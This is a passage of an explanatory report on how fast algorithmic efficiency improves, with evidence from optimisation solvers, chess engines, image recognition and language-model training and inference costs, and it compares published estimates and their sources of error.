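| Halving time | Yearly factor | Factor over ten years |
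|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 | 1 billion |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 33,000 |
| 9 months | 2.5 | 10,000 |
| 16 months | 1.7 | 180 |
| 24 months | 1.4 | 32 |

Small differences in the halving time have a large effect on long forecasts. Over ten years, a halving time of eight months gives about three times the efficiency gain of a halving time of nine months.

### Solvers on old and new machines

Programs that solve mathematical problems are easy to compare because the correct answer never changes and many old programs still run. A linear programming solver finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, that meets a set of linear constraints. Integer programming also requires some quantities, such as the number of lorries, to be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder.

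In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Grace collected figures from Robert Bixby, who helped develop two leading solvers. On one type of linear program, better methods had given a 3,300-fold speedup by 2004, while hardware had given a 1,600-fold speedup over the same period. The methods then improved little until 2011. Some integer solvers roughly doubled in speed every year, though Grace notes that integer programming attracted attention partly because it had improved so fast.

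Koch and colleagues later measured progress between 2001 and 2020. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports their finding that better methods made linear solvers 9 times faster and integer solvers 50 times faster, while hardware contributed a factor of 20. Multiplying these factors gives total speedups of 180-fold for linear solvers and 1,000-fold for integer solvers. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 42% of the linear speedup and 57% of the integer speedup. The 50-fold gain is a little over 20% a year, far slower than the earlier doubling, although the two studies used different sets of problems.

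A SAT solver looks for a way to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a computer from 2019, and solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a computer from 1999. The old computer had a 467 MHz processor and 1.5 gigabytes of memory, while the new one ran at 2.6 GHz and had 128 gigabytes. Each solver had 900 seconds per problem. The old solvers on the new computer solved about as many problems as the new solvers on the old computer, so two decades of better methods helped about as much as two decades of better hardware. Fichte and colleagues warn that no such comparison can be complete. They also had to choose problems that the old solvers or the old computer could handle but that were still hard enough to be interesting.

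Grace similarly found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware in the six domains she studied: SAT solving, games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. She recommends treating many of these figures as optimistic, because people tend to write about problems on which progress has been fast.

Her SAT data show how strong this bias can be. At competitions held between 2007 and 2011, the best time on 189 repeated problems fell by an average of 19% a year. The researcher João Marques-Silva, who chose his examples to illustrate fast progress, listed one problem that took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996. Faster hardware may account for some of that 16,000-fold speedup.

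Algorithms and hardware improve at surprisingly similar rates, given that different people work on them. The economist Robin Hanson suggests an explanation in *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*. There may always be plenty of good ideas for algorithms, but most of them need too much computation to explore on current machines, so faster hardware lets programmers try more of them. If he is right, a slowdown in hardware would also slow algorithmic progress.

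### Problem size and sudden improvements

In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that, in many areas, algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, object that the council's evidence came only from linear solvers. To get a broader sample, they took 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and traced the improvements through more than 1,100 research papers. Each family consists of methods for the same problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new method as an improvement only if it made the worst-case number of operations grow more slowly with the size of the problem, for example as n log n instead of n². They compared these improvements with the growth in processors' scores on a standard speed test from 1978 to 2017.

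| Problem size (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even on large problems. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, because a later method avoided the exponential number of operations that the first one needed. The median family improved faster than hardware only for problems with about a trillion items.

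As in the sorting example, a method whose number of operations grows more slowly with problem size saves more on larger problems. Finding the stored item closest to a given one originally took a number of operations proportional to the number of items, n. Later methods need only about log n, which makes them 15 times faster for 100 items and about 4 million times faster for 100 million. Grace found a weaker version of this pattern in the SAT competitions. Solving times fell by 9% a year for problems that had taken less than a second and by 24% for those that had taken more than 100 seconds, though some of the randomly generated problems did not follow this pattern.

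Growth rates ignore constant factors, so a method with a better growth rate could still be slower in practice. Sherry and Thompson checked this by counting the steps in the first and last methods of 65% of the families, and found that constant factors had hardly changed the size of the improvements. Matrix multiplication is an exception, because the methods with the best growth rates have such large constants that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has implemented them.

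Their survey covers only exact methods, so it leaves out most of machine learning, where the answers are approximate. It also excludes improvements that save memory or let more processors share the work. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how fast AI training should improve, but they show how misleading a single well-known example can be.

The survey also shows that progress on any one problem comes in jumps. Finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, the problem Bentley ran on the Cray and the TRS-80, took about n³ operations for a list of n numbers in 1977. By 1982 researchers had cut this to n, a trillion-fold reduction for a list of a million numbers. No further improvement in the growth rate is possible, because any method has to read all n numbers. An average yearly rate would describe neither the five years of rapid progress nor the decades without any.

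Across all 113 families, Sherry and Thompson counted 163 improvements on the original methods, or about two a year since 1940. A typical family had only one or two in its whole history. An average over many problems can therefore rise fairly steadily while most of them show no improvement. Improvements became less frequent after the 1970s. Some methods had already reached the theoretical optimum, and the remaining ideas may have been harder to find.

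### Chess on old and new computers

Chess has one of the longest records of any AI task, and the Elo system gives each program a rating based on its results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win. Thompson, Ge and Manso traced chess programs from 1957 to 2019 in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). Ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year, while the computing power the programs used grew by 38% a year. Programs with ten times the computing power were rated 242 points higher, and differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings.

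Hardware did not necessarily cause 88% of the progress, because programmers also improved their methods during those six decades. Comparing ratings with computing power alone attributes part of their work to hardware. Grace estimated from noisy data that hardware was responsible for about half of the progress.

Experiments can separate the two causes better. In 2021, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed two matches in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* and offered a prize to anyone who ran them. In the first, an old program plays on its original hardware, and the experimenter finds how little compute a new program needs to beat it. In the second, the new program plays on modern hardware, and the experimenter finds how much compute the old program needs to match it. Developers design programs for the computers of their time, so the new program has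 an added advantage in the second match because it is better adapted to fast machines. The compute-equivalent gain can therefore differ between the two matches.

Hippke had already tried a modern chess program on old hardware in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). A hardware overhang exists when computers are already fast enough for some capability but the algorithms are not good enough. Deep Blue used 480 special chess chips when it beat Kasparov in 1997. Hippke estimated that the later program Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994. He put the gain from better algorithms at two to three orders of magnitude in compute, or about ten years of progress.

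He repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), this time using measurements of how many positions Stockfish examines per second on different processors. This moved the date from 1994 to 1997. Programs running on the personal computers of their own time reached that level in about 2006, so the gap was still about ten years.

To measure how much speed matters, Hippke had Stockfish 8 play many games against a copy with half as much time. He then kept halving the time, for twelve halvings in total. Each row of the table has an eighth as many positions per move as the row above.

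| Positions examined per move | Elo rating | Points lost from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | – |
| 2.2 million | 3,240 | 62 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 210 |
| 34,000 | 2,716 | 314 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 813 |

A computer eight times as fast adds 813 points at the bottom of the table but only 62 at the top. Looking one move further ahead means examining several times as many positions, and once a program sees far enough to avoid most mistakes, a deeper search changes fewer of its decisions.

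This is why the split between hardware and algorithms depends on the time allowed per move. A program given three minutes examines 60 times as many positions as it would in three seconds. At that higher count, a faster processor adds fewer points, so hardware explains less of a given rating gain. The effect differs between programs. The benefit of doubling the number of positions examined fell below 70 points at about 1 million positions per move for Stockfish 8, but only at about 4 million for Houdini 3.

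Better algorithms also help less on very slow machines. Hippke found that Stockfish 8's advantage over older programs shrank on 1980s hardware, because no method can do much with so few operations.

For the opposite experiment, Hippke first ran Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, on modern hardware. It lost all 1,000 games to a recent version of Stockfish, so the result showed that Rebel was weaker but not by how much. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), he therefore compared two closer versions, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much compute (range 30 to 35) to match the new one. Good home processors became about eight times as fast over the same eight years.

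Running Stockfish 3 on eight times the compute raised its rating by 189 points. The total gap between the versions is 379 points on a list that includes many different programs and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, which pit versions against each other and exaggerate the differences. Hardware therefore accounts for 50% of the first gap or 30% of the second, and Hippke attributes the remaining 50% to 70% to algorithms. The share is similar when measured in doublings of compute. Algorithms contributed a factor of 32, or five doublings, and hardware a factor of eight, or three doublings, so algorithms account for five-eighths of the total, or about 63%.

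All of these games lasted 30 seconds or less. Hippke expected the same split in longer games, but his measurements for Stockfish 8 give some reason to doubt it, since extra speed added fewer points when the program had plenty of time. The rating gap between the two versions might also narrow in longer games, so it is unclear which way the split would move.

Converting ratings into compute adds another uncertainty. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses a formula based on the Stockfish team's tests, in which the efficiency gain is e raised to the rating difference divided by 143, so a doubling of efficiency corresponds to 99 points. By this formula, the 631 points between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 amount to an 83-fold gain, and 379 points to a 14-fold gain. Hippke's direct measurement, a 32-fold gain, lies between them. Giving the weaker program more compute until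 it matches the stronger one avoids the conversion, but this becomes impractical when the programs are decades apart.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the trend in chess ratings as linear and finds no jump as large as ten years' normal progress. The largest jump, in 2008, equalled about four years' progress. The Swedish rating list AI Impacts used switched to faster computers at about the time a new version of the program Rybka took the lead. Two other lists kept the same hardware and also recorded a jump, so better software must explain part of it.

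Another jump followed in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added NNUE, a small neural network that estimates how good a position is. Training such a network takes compute that a comparison of compute per move leaves out. Some of the gain that appears algorithmic may therefore come from hardware used in development. Christiano wanted to exclude such learned knowledge, or at least measure it, if the old program's developers could not have run the computation needed to produce it.

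Neural networks also perform worse on old machines. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a much larger network, would have been rated about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, while Stockfish 8 reached the same level with half the compute.

### Image recognition from 2012 to 2019

In machine learning, the fixed capability is usually a test score. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown used the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network that in 2012 beat earlier methods by a wide margin on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained publicly available versions of later networks and counted the operations each needed to match that accuracy. By 2019 the number had fallen by a factor of 44, which they report as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Doubling every two years, the rate usually given for Moore's law, would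 have produced about an 11-fold gain over the same seven years. For comparison, OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, gives a doubling time of 10 months for DNA sequencing and six years for solar energy.

Holding the target at the 2012 level makes the measurement clear but narrow. The measurement does not cover how much compute AlexNet would have needed to match the best accuracy of 2019, if it could have done so. It also counts only the final training run, not the experiments that led researchers to the better designs.

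A few researchers have instead measured how much modern methods improve an old system's results. Ho and colleagues cite Andrej Karpathy, who in 2022 rebuilt a 1989 neural network for reading handwritten digits and used modern methods to cut its error rate by 60%. This reduction cannot be converted directly into a compute-equivalent gain, because nobody knows how much extra compute the original method would have needed for the same improvement.

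In *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used published results instead of new training runs. They fitted a statistical model to many ImageNet classifiers, predicting each one's accuracy from the compute and data it used and the year it appeared. The model multiplies each classifier's compute by a factor that grows at a constant rate over time, and they estimated the rate that best fits the results. This let them estimate progress at many levels of accuracy, including levels that AlexNet never reached. Because the model assumes smooth progress, it cannot detect jumps.

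"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. This is equivalent to efficiency growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.4 to 8. The paper also found that better algorithms and more compute contributed about equally to the rise in accuracy.

The nine-month estimate is compatible with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, because its wide interval includes 16. Over seven years, though, the nine-month rate would give a gain of about 650-fold instead of 44-fold. The difference could be chance, or the newer methods may save more at higher accuracies, which the AlexNet target does not test.

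Another measure counts the data a system needs instead of its compute. Ho and colleagues report that Dorner (2021) found that deep reinforcement learning systems, neural networks that learn by trial and error, became twice as efficient in their use of experience every 5 to 18 months. These doubling times are not compute-equivalent gains, because a system can learn from less experience and still use more compute, for example by training on each example many times.

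## Estimates of algorithmic progress from published language models

Hernandez and Brown measured progress in image recognition by training the networks themselves. Doing the same with large language models would cost far more, so most estimates rely on results that developers have published. These estimates require each model's release date, training compute and performance. One method fits a single formula to all the models, in which a given amount of compute can count for more each year. Another measures how fast the least compute anyone has used to reach a chosen score falls over time.

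### A scaling law that improves each year

*Algorithmic progress in language models* uses the formula method. It starts from the scaling law L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Mᵇ, where N is the number of parameters and M the number of training tokens. The researchers replaced both numbers with effective amounts that grow over time:

effective N = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

effective M = M × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the date a model appeared, Y₀ is a reference date, and g and h are fitted growth rates. The scaling law then becomes

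L = E + (A/Nᵃ) × e^(−ag(Y − Y₀)) + (B/Mᵇ) × e^(−bh(Y − Y₀))

If two models have the same number of parameters (N) and training tokens (M), the newer one has a lower predicted loss. Training compute is about 6NM, so if effective parameters grow at rate g and effective data at rate h, effective compute grows at rate g + h. The compute needed for a fixed loss then halves every ln 2/(g + h) years. For example, if better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, the compute needed would halve every 8 months.

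The researchers gathered more than 400 models from about 200 papers and some tests of their own. They measured performance by the loss on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. Only 231 models had all the information needed for the formula. To keep a few papers from dominating the result, the main fit used at most three models from each paper, which removed about 50 more. The researchers then compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The version they chose has separate values of A and B for each text collection. It has no loss floor E, which could not be estimated reliably from the data, and omitting it hardly affected the halving time.

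The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year (range 1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to three. Pooling the ten best versions of the formula gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Anson Ho, a joint first author, reported in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* in February 2026 that a recalculation with updated data did not change the central estimate but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

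The central rate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. However, no newer model in the data matches an older one while using even 10,000 times less compute. Nobody trained a very large model with the methods of 2014, so the formula extrapolates from small old models and assumes that an improvement cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every size.

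It also assumes a constant rate of progress. The researchers tested this by letting the rate change once, at the start of a chosen year. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but the two rates differed little when the change was placed in any other year from 2016 to 2020. The researchers took this as weak evidence of a speed-up at best.

A harder problem is separating the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, because newer models usually have both and the fit uses few models. When the researchers left out the transformers, which removed nearly half of the data, the central estimate was still 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so the data no longer ruled out that methods had become worse.

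### Measuring the effect of compute separately

Researchers can separate the effects of compute from those of time by comparing models of different sizes that a developer trained with the same methods. Any difference between them should come from compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this with Meta's Llama models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

They first needed a measure of ability that works across several years, because new models soon answer nearly every question on any one benchmark. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then assumed that

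capability = k × ln(training compute) + q

where k is the benefit of extra compute and q is the quality of the methods and data. Three generations of Llama, with four models each, gave an average k of 0.168. With k fixed, the researchers could calculate q for every other model whose compute they knew. Among the models that led in capability when they appeared, q rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 a year.

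Small changes in k have a large effect on the estimated yearly gain because k divides the exponent. Data from Llama 2 alone give a k of 0.20 and a yearly gain of about 4x, while data from Llama 3.1 give 0.12 and about 20x. Including the statistical error in each estimate widens the range to between 1x (no progress) and 50x. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs so much and trusted its result less.

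They also estimated k from all models at once. A simple line fitted to capability against compute gives a k of 0.22 and a gain of 2.7 a year, because it attributes improvements from better methods to compute. A regression that includes the release date gives a gain of 20 a year (95% interval 7 to 40), which implies a k of about 0.12. The estimated annual gain can therefore differ sevenfold depending on how improvements are divided between compute and methods.

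Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the same idea with a different measure of capability, the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long humans take to do software tasks that the system completes half the time. Within the Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, the time horizon grew roughly as training compute to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

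A simplified version of Whitfill and colleagues' calculation turns this into an estimate of algorithmic progress. METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. If the horizon grows as effective compute to the power of 0.454, effective compute must grow about 14 times a year to produce that increase. If physical compute grew fourfold each year, the remaining factor of about 3.4 came from better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues used data from the individual models and estimated 3.5, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37.

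Their estimate includes some gains from post-training, the further training that teaches a text-predicting model to follow instructions or reason through problems. But its slope comes from only two model families, and the researchers inferred many of the time horizons from benchmark scores instead of testing the models. The fitted lines also bend slightly at the top. If the largest models gain less from extra compute than the fit assumes, algorithms must have contributed a factor of more than 3.5 a year.

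### The least compute that reaches a score

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used the other method, which needs no scaling law. He took estimates of training compute from Epoch AI and scores from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. He set thresholds every 5 points from 5 to 65. For each threshold, he listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute against their release dates.

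GPT-4 was the first model in Scher's data to score at least 20, in March 2023. By July 2025 eight models had set successive records at that threshold, and the fitted line falls by a factor of 8.6 a year. The median across the thresholds is a factor of 16 a year, a halving time of about three months. Scher also calculated an average that gives more weight to the thresholds he trusted. It comes to 57 a year, a halving time of about two months, and is the source of the 60 in his title.

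The yearly factor varies widely between thresholds. It is 2.1 at 50 points and about 30,000 at 45. The line at 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later with far less. The factor at 45 is so high because xAI had used more compute than that score required, not because training methods improved that much in a week.

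OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, and it performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain in a month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues give this example as a warning about the method, which they also tried, using overlapping bands of capability instead of thresholds. Their median estimate was about a tenfold gain a year, but one band gave 3 and a neighbouring one 400. They put the result in an appendix and called the method quite unreliable.

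Scher thought the reverse was true, because their main estimate depends on just 12 Llama models and the direct method uses more. He also recalculated each slope with one record-setting model removed at a time, and most stayed steep. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, argued in the comments that the result depended mainly on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew that claim. Shah still thought the slopes were too widely scattered for the method to be reliable.

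The method also has a bias that removing single models doesn't correct. It keeps only the lowest compute figure so far, so an underestimate can set a record, while an overestimate usually drops out. As more models appear, some underestimate is likely to set a new record even if methods don't improve. Scher's early versions gave rates of around 200 a year until he found errors in Epoch AI's figures for a few models, including one from the Qwen series. Restricting the data to the most certain compute estimates lowers his median to 13, while including the least certain raises it to 70.

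### The estimates side by side

Some of the intervals in this table are statistical, some only give the spread across model families or scores, and two are personal judgements.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss on text, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%); later 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5 | 2 to 37 (95%) |
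| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | Combined benchmark scale | 6 | 1 to 50 (across Llama families) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, regression | Combined benchmark scale | 20 | 7 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, least compute | Combined benchmark scale | 10 (median) | 2 to 400 (across capability bands) |
| Scher, least compute | Intelligence Index | 16 (median) | 2 to 30,000 (across thresholds) |
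| Scher, overall guess | All evidence | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Anson Ho, overall guess | All evidence | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The most recent estimate is Anson Ho's guess from February 2026, which is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training. He said he might give a different number on another day, but found it reassuring that different approaches all point to severalfold gains each year. However, the estimates are less independent than they look, because all those from 2025 use Epoch AI's figures for training compute, and two of them estimate the effect of compute partly from Llama 3.1.

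Comparisons between two models give a similar spread of estimates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as GPT-3 but scored substantially higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. From this, Anson Ho calculates a gain in algorithmic efficiency of 2 to 5 times a year. Scher compared two Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one scored higher with about a tenth of the compute, a rate of about 40 times a year, but it reasoned at length before answering and cost more to run.

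Scher also made a testable forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. He predicted that within a year somebody would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP (80% interval 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴). Shah forecast 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold gain, so their forecasts were closer than their argument suggested. The deadline passed in September 2026. A fair check needs scores on the version of the index that Scher used, and he expected its mix of benchmarks to change.

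### Errors that more models would not remove

The formula in *Algorithmic progress in language models* treats all developers as having equally good methods at a given date. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this is a problem if the quality of a developer's methods affects how much compute it uses.

Suppose methods improve threefold a year and compute grows fourfold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. Suppose also that, within any one year, developers with ten times the compute have methods twice as efficient. Their models perform as if they had 20 times the compute, but the fit includes only the tenfold difference, so it overestimates how much compute improves performance. It therefore underestimates the yearly growth in effective compute, at about 6.8-fold instead of 12-fold. Dividing by the fourfold growth in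 physical compute gives an estimated gain from methods of only 1.7 times a year.

The error can also go the other way. If developers with less compute have better methods, perhaps because they have no compute to waste, the fit underestimates the effect of compute. With the same numbers, but with the larger developers' methods half as efficient, the estimate would be 8.7 times a year instead of 3. More models of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error. Anson Ho called the objection potentially devastating for his 2024 paper and wrote that true growth could be as much as nine times slower. Dividing the fitted exponential rate by nine would leave a gain of about 12% a year.

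Another error comes from leaving out post-training compute. Public compute figures mostly cover pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but benchmark scores also reflect post-training. If a developer uses as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, a study that counts only pre-training makes the model look twice as efficient as it is. Scher believes post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models he used, though he names Grok 4 as an exception. The error grows if post-training's share of compute rises. Anson Ho knew of only one estimate of yearly progress in post-training itself, a threefold gain that Anthropic describes as informal and gives no reasoning for.

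The compute used to run a model distorts the estimates in a similar way. Scher took each reasoning model's score at its highest setting, so a model that writes a long chain of thought appears more efficient in training than one that answers at once. He thinks this matters little, because a single task usually costs little. In one study he cites, language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah replied that the cost of running the model does matter for the hardest tasks that currently have economic value.

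Developers may also train models to do well on particular benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks that at least one major developer had publicly reported with benchmarks that none had. Models' measured capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier. That difference could easily have arisen by chance. However, the test used only 19 benchmarks, and a benchmark that no developer reports can still resemble the tasks that developers train on. Anson Ho thinks the problem calls for only slightly more scepticism about fast rates of progress, because some of the models' improvement carries over to other tasks.

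### Catching up and moving the frontier

Some of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure two different kinds of progress. The first, which Scher calls catch-up, is how soon someone can match a capability with less compute than was first used to reach it. The least-compute method measures this directly. The second is progress at the frontier, which is how much new methods improve the best models for a given amount of compute.

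Catch-up can be faster because followers know that the capability is possible and may know how the first developer achieved it. They can also use the first model's answers as training data, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of the training compute. This saving depended on BERT already existing. Distillation lets developers repeat a known capability with less compute, but it doesn't show them how to build a model better than any so far. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore excluded distilled models from their main estimate. Scher kept them because followers will use whatever help they can get.

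Frontier progress is harder to observe than catch-up progress because it depends on how well old methods would have done with far more compute than anyone gave them. The chess experiment that runs an old program on a faster machine makes the same kind of comparison. Ho (2024), in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, asks which is larger, the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match those of 2024, or the compute that 2024 methods save in matching those of 2020. The two are equal only if a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Catch-up studies measure the saving, but forecasting the best future models requires knowing the extra compute, which researchers can only estimate by extrapolation.

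The catch-up figures are the relevant ones for estimating how soon more developers could train a model as good as today's best. If a model takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a smaller developer can use only a hundredth of that, the developer must wait 4.2 years if algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 3 a year, 1.5 years if the factor is 20, and 1.1 years if it is 60. Shah agreed with Scher that 3 is too low for this purpose. He suggested separate figures for catching up with models like Grok 3, whose developers made up for less efficient methods with extra compute, and for catching up with the GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

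The estimates that measure the effect of compute separately are a better guide to how fast the best models would improve if compute stopped growing. Their central figures are 3.5 and 6 times a year. On Ho, Denain and colleagues' scale, the leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, of which better methods and data alone would have supplied about 0.3 (range 0.1 to 0.5). Anson Ho's figure of 10 draws on both kinds of study, so using it for either question adds some error.

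### The cost of using a model

All of these figures describe training, whereas *The Price of Progress* estimates how fast the cost of using a model falls. The researchers took price lists for April 2024 to late 2025 from the Internet Archive and multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark to get the price of running the whole test. This way, a model with cheap tokens but very long answers doesn't look cheaper than it is. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, then fitted the logarithm of the test price to the model's score and the date.

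The price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Part of the fall came from cheaper hardware and part from companies cutting their profit margins. To remove the effect of margins, the researchers repeated the calculation with only open-weight models. Any company can host these, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of running them. The researchers then divided the remaining fall by the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year that they attribute to algorithms.

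The price of reaching 40% to 60% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond dropped suddenly for closed models but not for open ones, which is some direct evidence that profit margins matter. The method still assumes that open-weight models improve at the same rate as the best closed ones, and its results depend on which models are included. Using every model, instead of only the unbeaten ones, nearly halves the estimated rate at which prices fall.

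How fast prices fall also depends on the score. Prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, but by a factor of only 1.7 in the lowest. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming tasks, the researchers had only 21 prices, too few to rule out the possibility that there was no progress.

Price per token falls much faster than the price of running a whole test. Scher's median across score levels is a 37-fold drop per year, and he cites OpenAI's statement that 40-fold is a reasonable estimate. These figures don't account for the growing length of answers, and they include the effects of hardware and competition, so they are a poor measure of algorithmic progress.

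*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, compares the threefold figure for use with the eight-month halving time for training and a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. As halving times, the three are 7.5, 8 and 6 months. But equal rates in training and use would not mean equal progress. If developers divide training compute evenly between a larger model and more text, a model's size grows as the square root of its training compute. A ninefold saving in training compute then reduces the model's size, and the compute needed for each token, only threefold, so a gain of 3 times a year in use corresponds to 9 times a year in training. Developers often train a small model on extra text instead, which reduces the compute needed to use it but increases the compute needed to train it, so neither rate can be substituted for the other.

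## Experiments on where the efficiency gains come from

Published results show how fast the compute needed for a given score has fallen, but not which changes in method caused the fall. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's newsletter, explains why the higher estimates are puzzling. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, methods would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and DeepSeek-V3. Yet both models are transformers, and their designs don't look very different. Several researchers have looked for the source of such gains by training models with and without particular changes.

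### Removing one change at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablation experiments on a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. In an ablation experiment, researchers replace one component of a system with an older one and measure how much worse the system performs. For each version, they tried several learning rates and measured the compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

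| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalise the numbers entering each layer's main operation, not those leaving it | 1.87 |
| Train with the optimiser AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Use rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of each token's position | 1.44 |
| Use the activation function SwiGLU instead of GELU | 1.17 |
| Use a simpler normalisation formula | 1.09 |
| Choose a different learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

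No single change doubled efficiency, but some have benefits that the compute needed for a fixed loss doesn't measure. Normalisation, for example, makes training more reliable by keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range.

The comparison of optimisers also leaves out training time. AdamW is a variant of Adam, and the two performed almost identically. Plain gradient descent needed 1.67 times as much compute, and the ratio stayed about the same for models of different sizes. But Gundlach and colleagues had to give plain gradient descent favourable settings, including a batch of only 64 sequences, and found it nearly impossible to scale up with batches of more than 128. Their sequences were 128 tokens long, so a batch of 128 contains about 16,000 tokens, compared with millions in large training runs. Training with small batches takes many more sequential steps, so AdamW's advantage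 in training time could be much larger than its advantage in compute.

The gains also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes at once (the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule) to get a transformer similar to the original 2017 design. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient. They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before transformers, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory. Here the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. Both measured figures come from curves fitted to many models. Individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9, so the amount of overlap is uncertain.

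They suggest that an old component may work worse in a modern design than in its original one. If so, each ablation overestimates the benefit of the newer component.

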